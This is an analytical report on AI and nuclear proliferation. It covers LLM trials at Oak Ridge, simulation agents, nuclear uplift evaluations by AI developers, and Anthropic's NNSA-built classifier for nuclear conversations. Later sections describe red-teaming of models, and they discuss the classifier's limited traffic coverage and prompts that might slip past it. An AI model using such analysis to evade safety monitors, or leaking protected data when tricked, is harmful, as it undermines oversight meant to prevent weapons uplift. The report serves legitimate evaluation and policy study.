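| Ranking medical isotopes | A mostly correct account of what Oak Ridge's research reactor can make | Missed recent research and overstated how exclusive some production methods were |
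| Turning laser scans of a room into MCNP geometry | A plausible outline of a program | The researchers had already tried and discarded the approach |
| Predicting damage in ageing concrete | Working code that made good predictions on synthetic data | Other code, for a related problem, often failed to run |
| Reviewing corrosion in molten salts | A correct list of open questions | Missed the most advanced studies |

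An expert could easily spot some of the mistakes. One model gave a fusion team the right equation for removing heat, then suggested a coolant speed of 50,000 metres per second, well over 100 times the speed of sound in air. It also invented references. The team warned that such answers could mislead someone unfamiliar with the subject.

The SCALE failure is the most relevant to export controls. The team gave ChatGPT user manuals and simple sample inputs, but it still could not write a usable file. The researchers thought this unsurprising for software that is not open, and Almeldein and colleagues call the lack of access to restricted codes and data the most significant limitation across the projects. Licensing SCALE had apparently made it harder for an AI model to learn, as well as harder for foreign engineers to obtain. That effect may not last, because the team used GPT-4 and newer models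 are much better at writing code and working from a manual.

The workshop teams judged their own results, and nobody compared their work with that of similar teams working without AI. One team said it had not checked the accuracy of what its code produced. The trials therefore show what experts found useful in early 2025, but they do not measure uplift.

### Enrichment and reprocessing were not on the list

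Allison and Herzog cite only the workshop for their statement that language models may guide decisions about centrifuge cascade design, reactor modelling and reprocessing. The workshop supports this only for reactor modelling, and even there the models could plan the work but not write the input.

None of the 14 projects dealt with enrichment cascades or reprocessing. In the two closest, a fusion team asked which reactor materials would become less radioactive if made with a different mix of isotopes, and the medical isotope team asked what Oak Ridge could make and process, and how valuable it would be. Neither asked how to enrich uranium or recover plutonium from used fuel.

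The claim could still be true. Allison and Herzog also argue that AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models good at all of science, so abilities useful to a weapons programme will come as a by-product. That is reasonable to expect, but the workshop gives some reason for caution, since models with a lot of general physics knowledge still failed with specialised software. Tests on cascades and plutonium chemistry are needed to find out how well models handle those subjects.

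The model that successfully described Oak Ridge's isotope production combined facts from scattered public sources. This saves a researcher time, but it is also more relevant to proliferation than the citation suggests, because the Energy Department has said Part 810 may cover this kind of "interpretation or analysis."

### Agents that write the input and run the code

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can write a file, run a program, read the result and try again. This suits transport studies, where much of the work is writing, debugging and checking the input rather than running the simulation (*PHITSBench*, 2026).

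Zavier Ndum Ndum, a doctoral student at Texas A&M University, built an early example called AutoFLUKA, which prepares input for the Monte Carlo transport code FLUKA, runs the code and processes the results. According to Texas A&M Engineering's *Using Text Generating AI to Power Nuclear Research* (2025), Ndum chose FLUKA partly because he had no access to MCNP, but the two codes are similar enough that others could easily repeat his method with MCNP. MCNP's licence influenced which code he automated first but did not keep him from working out the method.

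Other researchers have since extended the idea. *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations* (2026) describes agents for PHITS, a Japanese transport code, that use existing language models instead of a specially trained one. *PHITSBench* tests models on the same code by running the input they write, a stricter test than checking whether it looks right. *AutoSAM* (2026) presents an agent that writes input for SAM, a code for analysing advanced reactors. By October 2026, *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reported that agents were automating all three stages (input, running and processing) of reactor, shielding and medical simulations.

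None of these four systems was made for MCNP, SCALE or OpenMC. Of the three, OpenMC would be the easiest to automate, because anyone can download it and its documentation is public. The Oak Ridge team that failed with SCALE recommended open-source tools with extensive documentation and examples.

Ndum also built RADIANT-LLM, which answers questions about nuclear safety, security and safeguards from a collection of technical documents. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with the question. The answer can include citations, so an engineer can check it.

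In *RADIANT-LLM*, Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested the retrieval system of that name on design guidance for used-fuel storage. Its scores on two measures stayed between 85 and 98 percent as the size of the document collection changed, which still leaves mistakes for an engineer to find. Commercial models that answered the same questions without the retrieval system made markedly more errors, including in their citations. This comparison shows that access to the right documents helps a great deal, but not that RADIANT-LLM would beat a commercial model with the same documents.

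In Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating Nuclear Engineering Research with AI* (2026), Ndum's supervisor, Yang Liu, said that undergraduates learned the simulation programs faster with these tools, but he gave no measurements. If he is right, the tools teach some of the practical skills that students used to get from classes and colleagues. That is useful to a university but could be an export-control concern, because Part 810 counts training as assistance.

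### When the model does the calculation

A chatbot that explains how a Monte Carlo code works does roughly what a textbook does. The user still has to get a copy of the code, describe a problem in the right format and judge whether the answer makes sense. An agent can take over the formatting and some of the judging. If the code rejects an input file, the agent can read the error message and correct the file. The Oak Ridge team thought this would help with SCALE, and suggested software that would check each input automatically so that a model could keep improving it.

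A simulation file that runs may still describe the wrong problem. The October 2026 review sketches an agent for simulating particle collisions that checks whether the results conserve energy and reports the runs that fail. Such checks catch physically impossible results, but they would not catch a mistake in describing a reactor if the simulation then ran correctly. To find that mistake, an engineer needs experience or a comparison with a similar experiment. An agent therefore does more of the clerical work than of the expert judgement, at least until someone shows that it can spot such errors reliably.

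A result calculated for a user's own plant is new, so the agent's developer cannot easily rely on Part 810's exclusion for public information.

When a model runs calculations, the input file also gives better evidence of what the user wants than a question about neutron transport would, because it describes the materials and their arrangement. The IAEA judged Iran's calculations by the problem they were meant to solve, and a company that hosts an agent could see directly what problem a user's calculations address. RSICC, which licenses MCNP, has to rely mostly on what applicants tell it.

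Reactor companies regard their designs as trade secrets and may refuse to use a service that inspects their files. Someone planning to help a weapons programme could avoid such a service by running a downloadable language model with OpenMC on a private computer.

### A benchmark "for energy production only"

Full reactor simulations can take hours or days, so engineers also train surrogate models, which learn from earlier simulations to give quick approximate answers. Most of these models do not process language. *CTF4Nuclear* (Price, Riva and colleagues, 2026) provides a public dataset for comparing them, with twelve scores for tasks such as forecasting and handling noisy measurements. In the first round, on a simulated molten salt reactor, only one method had a better average score than assuming that the last known state would continue.

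The researchers answered a conference checklist question about what they had done to prevent misuse by saying that they saw no high risk "at this time" because the reactor concepts were "specifically designed for energy production only".

Their conclusion is sound, but their reason for it is weak. A reactor's purpose does not determine what it can make, which is why the Energy Department kept ordinary power reactors under Part 810. Their reason also does not fit one of their five systems, the TRIGA Mark II, a 250-kilowatt research reactor that does not generate electricity. It is far too small to make much plutonium, but India used a larger research reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 test.

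The data have little to do with making weapons material. They mostly record temperatures, coolant flow and power as operating conditions change, which helps engineers monitor a reactor when they have few sensors. They do not explain how to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and a surrogate model trained on them would be of little use for any other problem.

That reasoning could lead to a different conclusion for another release. One Oak Ridge team that wanted to build a surrogate for Shift, the laboratory's own Monte Carlo code, found no public data to train it on. If a laboratory produced the data with a controlled code, the surrogate could give users some of the results they would otherwise need a licence to obtain. The laboratory would then have to assess which problems the surrogate could solve, regardless of the reactor's purpose.

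### Drafting licence documents

A power company that wants to raise a reactor's output usually has to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to amend its licence. To write the request, staff need to understand the plant's technical specifications, similar requests the commission has approved, and many other documents. Idaho National Laboratory's *AI approach to interpret TS* (2026) argues that a language model could help by identifying which safety systems a change would affect, and that it could also make approval easier and reduce the cost of drafting.

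Companies have made similar arguments. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft on nuclear-powered shipping, says AI can analyse past licensing data so that engineers can draft documents faster and then review them. Westinghouse has trained a model on its own proprietary data.

Regulators could also use such tools, since their reviewers must follow a question through many documents and drawings. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026) presents a search system for this work, meant to assist experts, not replace them. Canada's nuclear regulator helped fund *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), a project on regulatory compliance, along with the country's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council and the power company Ontario Power Generation. This funding does not mean that the regulator will accept documents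 written by AI.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, opposes using these tools to write licensing documents. In the institute's study *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the companies misunderstand what licensing is for. An applicant has to work out what could go wrong at a plant and how to control it, and the documents record that work. If a model writes them, the people responsible for the plant may never think through those risks. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a Microsoft demonstration in which the user asks a model to explain a diagram from a licence renewal application, and they argue that anyone who needs that explanation is not qualified to work on the application.

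They also doubt that the models are accurate enough. They cite an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95 to 99 percent reliability expected of nuclear systems. The comparison is weak because the models answered short questions from memory, whereas a licensing tool can search the plant's documents, and because a safety system's reliability is a different measure from the share of facts a model gets right. The models tested are also out of date.

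Guerra and Khlaaf make a more convincing point about human reviewers. People tend to trust the output of automated systems, and a fluent draft with one wrong dose limit may be harder to correct than an obviously bad one. They expect careful checking to take longer than writing the document without AI. They base this on a study in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools, but a study of programming with tools from early 2025 is a poor guide to licensing in 2026. Neither side has published a direct test of whether licensing staff with AI produce safer applications or finish them faster.

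Such a test would need questions suited to the industry. Nuclear Engineering International has reported that benchmarks are planned for AI systems that work with nuclear documents, because existing AI tests do not meet the sector's needs on safety, regulation and security. Even a good score would not fully resolve the AI Now Institute's concern, since an accurate draft can still leave the applicant's staff with a poor understanding of their plant. A regulator could check that understanding more directly by questioning the staff.

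### Keeping codes and documents inside the laboratory

Guerra and Khlaaf also object that licensing tools could help weapons spread. According to Microsoft's proposal, a model needs "real-time and project specific data" as well as old applications, so a reactor company might have to send its designs to an AI provider. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that providers lack the expertise to recognise sensitive nuclear information, that attackers could trick a model into revealing it, and that a model trained on such data could retain some of it.

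Calling the knowledge needed for power stations and for weapons "analogous" goes too far. Most licensing documents cover subjects such as cooling and radiation protection, and the public can already read many of them. Documents about an enrichment or reprocessing plant would be much more sensitive. Even ordinary reactor designs can fall under Part 810 if they are not public, and a company that let a provider's foreign employees read them could be making an export without realising it.

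The Oak Ridge team that planned reactor experiments typed only questions into ChatGPT and uploaded no data, which protected the laboratory's information but limited what the model could do. Several teams asked for better options, such as secure platforms run by their own institution and models trained securely to use export-controlled codes. Ndum and colleagues similarly called for a locally controlled system for handling documents.

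In such a system, the language model, the code and the documents stay on computers that the laboratory manages. The laboratory decides who may log in, and nothing goes to an outside company. The existing licence terms would still apply. For example, RSICC's rules for shared computers require a licence for every administrator who can open MCNP's files. Enforcing that rule would make little sense if an agent were allowed to send the same files to a commercial chatbot.

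Local control does not make a model's answers more accurate, and the model itself becomes something to protect. A model that has learned to write good SCALE input can do some of what the Oak Ridge team could not get ChatGPT to do. If the laboratory later shared that model, recipients could gain this ability without receiving the SCALE code, so the model would need its own export review.

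## What tests of AI models show about nuclear uplift

Uplift is the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other sources already give. To measure it, a tester has to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. AI developers have tested models' nuclear knowledge since 2024, but mostly without such a comparison, and the most careful public trial did not cover enrichment or reprocessing.

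### OpenAI's tests of o1

In December 2024 OpenAI published three nuclear-related tests of o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. For the most realistic test, OpenAI recruited nine specialists with industry and government experience, who held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI used this version to see the worst case. After studying the company's risk levels and taking a quiz on them, the specialists judged how far each conversation would help someone make a nuclear weapon or a radiological one, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

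| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 expert conversations | Steps in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon | 32 low risk, 10 medium |
| 222 multiple-choice questions | Nuclear engineering, from reactor physics and enrichment to theft of material and weapons physics | 20 percent better than the older GPT-4o |
| 87 multiple-choice questions | Expert and tacit knowledge on nine topics, including enrichment technology and sabotage | 70 percent correct |

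The experts first rated four of the conversations high risk, but other experts reviewed and lowered all four ratings. The released version of o1 refused every medium and high prompt.

OpenAI asked for a second opinion only when the first rating was high, and it described no check on the conversations rated low. The procedure could therefore correct ratings that were too high but not ones that were too low. The reviewers may have been right about all four, but rechecking only the high ratings tends to understate the risk. Disagreement over almost a tenth of the conversations also suggests that the result depended considerably on who rated them.

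Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the questions for the other two tests. OpenAI described the 222 questions as a mix of ordinary reactor physics and weapons topics. A model could therefore raise its total score by learning standard nuclear engineering, and the total would not show which topics it had improved on.

The 87 questions were harder, and some required calculations or knowledge from more than one field. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 70 percent but gave no score for human experts, so the result is difficult to interpret. Written questions can also test only the part of tacit knowledge that somebody has managed to write down. And the test supplied a list of possible answers, which an engineer with a faulty machine wouldn't have.

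OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but said this judgement was "limited by what we can test". It had used no classified information or Restricted Data, so it could not properly assess some steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a full test would need the Department of Energy's involvement. This is a serious gap, because a tester who doesn't know the secret answer may be unable to tell a correct new idea from a plausible mistake.

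### Why OpenAI stopped rating nuclear risk

In April 2025 OpenAI revised the policy that determines which dangers it must test for before releasing a model. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has capability thresholds, and OpenAI promises not to release a model that crosses one until adequate protections are in place. Nuclear and radiological risk became a "research category", which has no thresholds.

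OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these five criteria nuclear risk failed to meet. It explained that basic design information is public, but that a working weapon requires extensive classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that are hard to get. It also said that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

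The point about fissile material is a good reason to think the risk is smaller than it might seem. The point about secrecy doesn't support that conclusion, because a risk can be large even if a company can't measure it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations", so moving nuclear risk out of them partly reflects how poor the tests were.

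After the change, OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they do. It also said its research would prioritize nuclear risks over radiological ones because the harm would probably be much greater. But it no longer has to establish before each release how much nuclear help a model could give without those protections.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has the same gap. It includes nuclear attacks in its definition of the risks the company manages, but its tier for models that give novices meaningful help mentions only biological and chemical threats. A model that gave a novice meaningful help with a nuclear weapon would therefore not clearly reach that tier.

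OpenAI's recent model reports follow the new categories. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) opens with ratings for the three tracked risks. The main finding in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework doesn't require an equivalent rating for nuclear ability.

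### How Google and Anthropic treat nuclear risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A model reaches this threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add to expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also puts nuclear information in this combined category.

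Under Google's approach, a model could in principle reach the threshold through nuclear ability alone, which is an advantage over OpenAI's tiers. But Google gives one result for four kinds of weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how close a model came on nuclear questions.

The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 policy cover chemical and biological weapons. The company deals with nuclear risk separately, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has tested Anthropic's Claude models.

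These frameworks mostly focus on whether a model could turn a novice or a small group into a serious threat. That focus suits biology better than nuclear weapons, because the countries that have made their own weapons material did so through large state organisations. The greater concern may be an experienced engineer working for a government. A modest improvement in that engineer's work could matter more than a large improvement in the work of a novice who has no access to centrifuges. OpenAI's definition of its nuclear research category comes closer to covering this danger, because it includes models that could "significantly accelerate" a nuclear threat while the people behind it stay undetected.

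### A trial with a control group

In July 2026, researchers from Amazon and its partner Nemesys Insights published a trial that made the necessary comparison. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some used a pre-release AI model, and others had only an internet search engine (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*).

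In the nuclear part, 46 people used the model from the start and 44 worked without it. Another 45 planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one. No participant had taken more than two courses in nuclear science. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

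Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if, for both new and revised plans, a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant. The nuclear plans did not meet this standard. The radiological plans did, so the company changed the model's training and content filters. In a second test, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

The experts also judged the model's teaching and rated 26 percent of its nuclear assistance as equal to or better than an expert's, yet the plans did not become materially better. A good answer apparently did not help much when the user couldn't apply it or could have found something similar by searching. This is a reason to be cautious about tests like those of o1, which examined the model's answers rather than what people achieved with them.

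But the nuclear result applies to a narrow situation. The participants played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain nuclear material and take it across a border. They did not have to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or design a weapon. The strict definition of material uplift could also miss smaller improvements. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions. The trial is good evidence that this model did not greatly help inexperienced smugglers, but it provides little evidence about how much the model would help a government with a centrifuge plant.

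### Theft and sabotage as a way around secrecy

AI developers as a group have also concentrated on criminals and terrorists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and reported on them in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). The organisers limited the discussion to the security of civilian material and sites, partly to avoid highly classified information about weapons.

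The nuclear security experts at the workshops said the two worst outcomes were theft of enough material for a possible nuclear device and sabotage that released large amounts of radiation. They thought AI was more likely to make these existing threats worse than to create new ones. A model might combine scattered public documents to find weaknesses in a site, help plan an attack, or write messages that deceive the staff.

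Civilian nuclear organisations have long published a great deal about safety and operations. This may have been less risky when an attacker had to request and read each document.

The Frontier Model Forum concluded that an attacker's main obstacle was getting high-quality nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge. It suggested that strengthening nuclear sites might therefore matter more than testing the models. This is sensible advice against a terrorist group, which would have to steal the material. A state can make its own, but only if it knows how to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, so a lack of knowledge can be what keeps it from getting the material.

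The forum wants to develop shared tests that use no classified information. These tests are easier to run and publish, but they could lead developers to keep studying theft because production is too secret to study.

### How far models have advanced since o1

The results for o1 are now mainly of historical interest. Allison and Herzog wrote in 2025 that in about two years models had gone from matching undergraduates on some standardised tests to showing specialised scientific and engineering skills. They cited research in which models produced new proofs and reaction mechanisms. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

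The claim that language models can only repeat published science is therefore no longer credible. OpenAI's point about classified expertise is also weaker now, because secrecy keeps a fact out of a model's training data but may not stop a capable model from working it out.

But a weapons programme involves more than solving well-defined problems. Its engineers would also have to choose the right problems, check their answers without the secret test data, and build something that worked. Progress in mathematics and chemistry does not show how well a model would help with those steps, and neither do the Oak Ridge trials, which used older models.

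### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog think AI could make secret weapons programmes much harder to detect. They built a mathematical model of a race between technologies that help a state hide a programme and technologies that help others find it. Their index is the difference between two scores:

gap = hiding score − detection score

Allison and Herzog set the starting values at 20 for hiding and 50 for detection, so the gap begins at −30. These unitless values reflect the common view that detection is well ahead today, and are not measurements. Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic for organising thinking about the race, not meant to predict the future.

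The hiding score rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 120, a ceiling that stands for physical limits such as how much material a plant can process. The detection score rises by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh, because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. The gap then determines the chance of discovering a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

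Under this formula, the chance of detection drops sharply around zero, from about 98 percent when hiding is 10 points behind to about 12 percent when it is 10 points ahead. The chance never falls below 10 percent. Allison and Herzog also assume a 5 percent chance each year that some state will attempt a secret programme, and they add up the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

| Time for hiding technology to double at first | When hiding overtakes detection | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | With large early investment in detection | If a wide gap also tempts more states |
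|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | after 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 25 months | after 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 7 months | after 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

Simple multiplication almost reproduces the third column. Once hiding is ahead, about 90 percent of attempts escape detection, so each remaining year adds 5 percent times 90 percent, or 0.045. The fastest scenario has 8.9 years remaining, which gives 0.40. Even if hiding is far ahead from the first day, the total cannot exceed 0.45 unless more states make attempts. In the last column, Allison and Herzog let the yearly rate rise to as much as four times its original level. They acknowledge that they had no precedent for these numbers and chose them for plausibility.

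The starting values also matter more than Allison and Herzog suggest. They write that their results are robust as long as detection starts ahead. But if hiding starts at 10 instead of 20, the number of undetected attempts their equations give falls from 0.17 to less than 0.01 in the slowest scenario, and only from 0.40 to about 0.37 in the fastest.

The model's main policy conclusion is that better detection works against slow or moderate progress in hiding, but not against very fast progress. This is largely because of the ceiling. Even with the extra investment, detection reaches only 82 points within the decade, while hiding can approach 120. If progress is fast, hiding must therefore eventually outpace detection, unless somebody improves detection further or restrains the technology.

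The fastest growth rate comes from general progress in AI. Doubling a model's ability at mathematics or programming does not necessarily double a state's ability to hide an enrichment plant, which still needs a building, equipment and uranium. The index is useful for working out what would follow if AI did have that effect, but it is not evidence that AI does.

### Why the old barriers may hold

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, expects AI and other new technologies to have little net effect. He argues that a country with access to a technology must still learn to use it, fit it into its existing programme, and deal with other governments' responses. A programme may lack the managers and factories to act on good advice, or may already be committed to a different method.

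Montgomery uses Khan's network as a test case because it offered customers about as much help as any proliferator could hope for. Its customers lacked the skill to use what they bought, and they all relied on the same parts, which intelligence agencies could track. AI may have similarly mixed effects: Montgomery notes that it could help engineers prototype centrifuge parts, but could also help other governments find the places that make them.

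Specialists who advise governments have reached a similar conclusion. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year collecting expert views on AI and weapons of mass destruction through interviews, a survey and a workshop. They judged that AI had so far brought gradual change rather than a revolution. Their nuclear section is headed "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", which suggests that AI will do more to improve existing programmes than to help new countries start them.

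Bajema and Zarka base their case in part on AI's need for large amounts of relevant data, since much weapons work is physical and has never been turned into data. This objection applies more strongly to specialised systems than to general models that can reason from basic science. They relied on expert judgement because there were few real cases to study, and they published in September 2025, before the latest advances. Their institute also helped run the Frontier Model Forum's workshops, so the agreement between the two studies is not fully independent confirmation.

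Allison and Herzog reply to Montgomery that past technologies were mostly hardware, whereas AI is general-purpose and already in wide commercial use, so states will have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone operations. The comparison supports their point about adopting AI itself, but the hobbyists had already practised the skill the military needed, whereas using chatbots at work does not give people practice in running a centrifuge plant.

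The two sides may also have different countries in mind. Allison and Herzog base their 5 percent on about ten advanced states that already understand the whole fuel cycle. Montgomery's barriers are weakest in those states because they have good engineers and institutions, but they also least need an AI adviser. Badly organised states have the most to gain from advice, but Montgomery expects them to waste it. AI would make the most difference if it helped a country between these two groups, with competent engineers who lack experience in one or two important fields.

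Better efficiency could also make detection harder. If AI shortened a programme by several years, inspectors would have less time to find it, even if no new country had started one. The experts' finding is therefore compatible with part of Allison and Herzog's warning.

### What evidence would decide between them

Future evidence about secret programmes will not settle the question soon. The model predicts less than one undetected attempt per decade in most scenarios, and ten years without a discovery could mean either that no state had tried or that one had hidden its attempt.

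A controlled trial on ordinary industrial work would be more informative. Researchers could give three groups of trained engineers an unfamiliar, non-nuclear machine with recurring faults. One group would have only the manuals, one would also have an AI model, and one would have the manuals and an experienced adviser. If the engineers with AI did nearly as well as those with the adviser, then missing tacit knowledge would be a weaker barrier than Montgomery thinks. If they did no better than those with only the manuals, the barrier would look strong. The trial would need no weapons information, and researchers could repeat it with each new generation of models.

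Researchers could test Montgomery's argument about organisation by including both well-managed and badly managed teams in their studies. If AI helped only the well-managed teams, it would probably speed up capable states and do little for countries like Libya. If newcomers with AI finished complex civilian nuclear plants much faster than similar countries had before, this would support Allison and Herzog, although money and foreign suppliers would also affect the results.

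Governments would have to test the steps that depend on classified information. They could briefly report whether a model gave correct help beyond what is public, without revealing the questions. AI's effect on detection is easier to measure openly, because analysts could search satellite images and trade records for known nuclear sites with and without it. Measuring how well AI helps a state hide a site would be harder, and a government that measured this would have good reason to keep the results secret.

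## Anthropic's nuclear classifier and the sorting of engineering questions

AI developers have to decide now which nuclear questions their models will answer, though governments may take years to measure how much help the models can give. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier to help with part of this work. The classifier, which Anthropic built with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, sorts nuclear conversations with Claude models into concerning and benign. It raised no false alarms in a small test but some in real use. Outsiders still do not know where it sets the boundary between reactor work and weapons work.

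### How the NNSA and Anthropic built it

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its staff red-teamed the model, meaning they attacked it to find its weaknesses before someone else did. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The NNSA could check the model's answers against classified knowledge, which OpenAI could not do when it tested o1.

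After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that distinguish talk of developing a nuclear weapon from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier, which it compares to an email spam filter.

The NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified knowledge, and Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' private conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented, or synthetic, prompts. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 test cases, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier,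 and they repeated the cycle.

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build something similar. But the partnership soon ran into trouble when, in early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to the NNSA, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

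A long break would matter because the NNSA drew up its indicators after testing models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models are better at combining scattered facts. Anthropic can retrain the classifier by itself, but it cannot check a new indicator against classified knowledge.

### What the test figures imply

The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts in the test. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, the share of concerning prompts, p, must satisfy

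p × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962

which makes p about 73 percent. A set of 300 would therefore have held about 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones. Anthropic's percentages and FedScoop's total do not fix the exact counts, but 12 misses among about 230 concerning prompts would fit both, with 80 to 90 benign prompts making up the rest.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 80 benign prompts is (1 − f)^80. This chance is still 5 percent when f is 3.7 percent, so the test cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that the classifier wrongly flags up to about one benign conversation in 27. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but a test on 80 invented prompts cannot support such a broad conclusion.

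The rate matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 nuclear conversations is concerning. Among 100,000 such conversations, 100 would be concerning, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them.

| Rate of false alarms | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 percent | 95 | 3,696 | 97 percent |
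| 1 percent | 95 | 999 | 91 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 95 | 100 | 51 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 95 | 10 | 10 percent |

All four false-positive rates are compatible with a perfect score on 80 benign prompts. At the highest rate, 79 percent of the flags would still be wrong even if concerning conversations were ten times as common. Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts without an error to show with the same confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent.

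The headline accuracy of 96 percent is even less informative, because it depends on what share of conversations are harmful. In the imagined traffic, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate but would miss every harmful conversation.

The test may also have been too easy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the same prompts served both purposes, the score would partly measure how well the classifier had learned those examples. Even if the test used different prompts, Anthropic had generated them from the NNSA's examples, and someone hiding a weapons project might write differently.

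### What happened in real traffic

Anthropic first used the classifier as an experiment on an undisclosed percentage of Claude conversations. That percentage limits how many concerning conversations the classifier can catch. If it monitored a tenth of the traffic, for example, it would catch at most about a tenth of them, even if it made no errors.

The classifier raised some false alarms during what Anthropic called recent events in the Middle East, probably the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. More people asked Claude about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, hierarchical summarization, reviews several flagged conversations together, and this extra context allowed it to correctly identify them as harmless.

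This arrangement is sensible because many people asking about the same headline look much less suspicious as a group than individually. But news is probably the easiest kind of false alarm to clear. When an engineer asks an unusual question about plutonium, there are no similar questions from other users to provide context. A second review also has to be very good to make up for a poor first one. At the highest false-alarm rate in the table, a review that cleared 95 percent of the wrong flags would still leave about 185 of them, twice the number of correct flags.

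Anthropic also reported that its red teamers, who did not know about the classifier, entered deliberately concerning prompts into Claude during routine tests, and that the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because nobody wrote the prompts with the classifier in mind. But the prompts were still meant to look dangerous, and Anthropic did not say how many there were.

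People have to make the difficult decisions. According to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic was recruiting an enforcement analyst for "Radiological & Nuclear Harms" in July 2026. For this and similar jobs, it offered salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s and sought experts in fields such as biology and explosives who could also think like an attacker. If Anthropic has only a few such analysts, every hour they spend on a student's wrongly flagged homework is an hour they can't spend on a real case.

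### Whether Claude knows anything worth protecting

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and co-wrote the AI Now Institute's study of licensing tools, has a more basic objection. She considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "a magic trick and security theater", according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

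Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it built the classifier because more capable models need closer watching. On that view, the classifier is a precaution against what later models can do, so it makes sense to have it working before they arrive.

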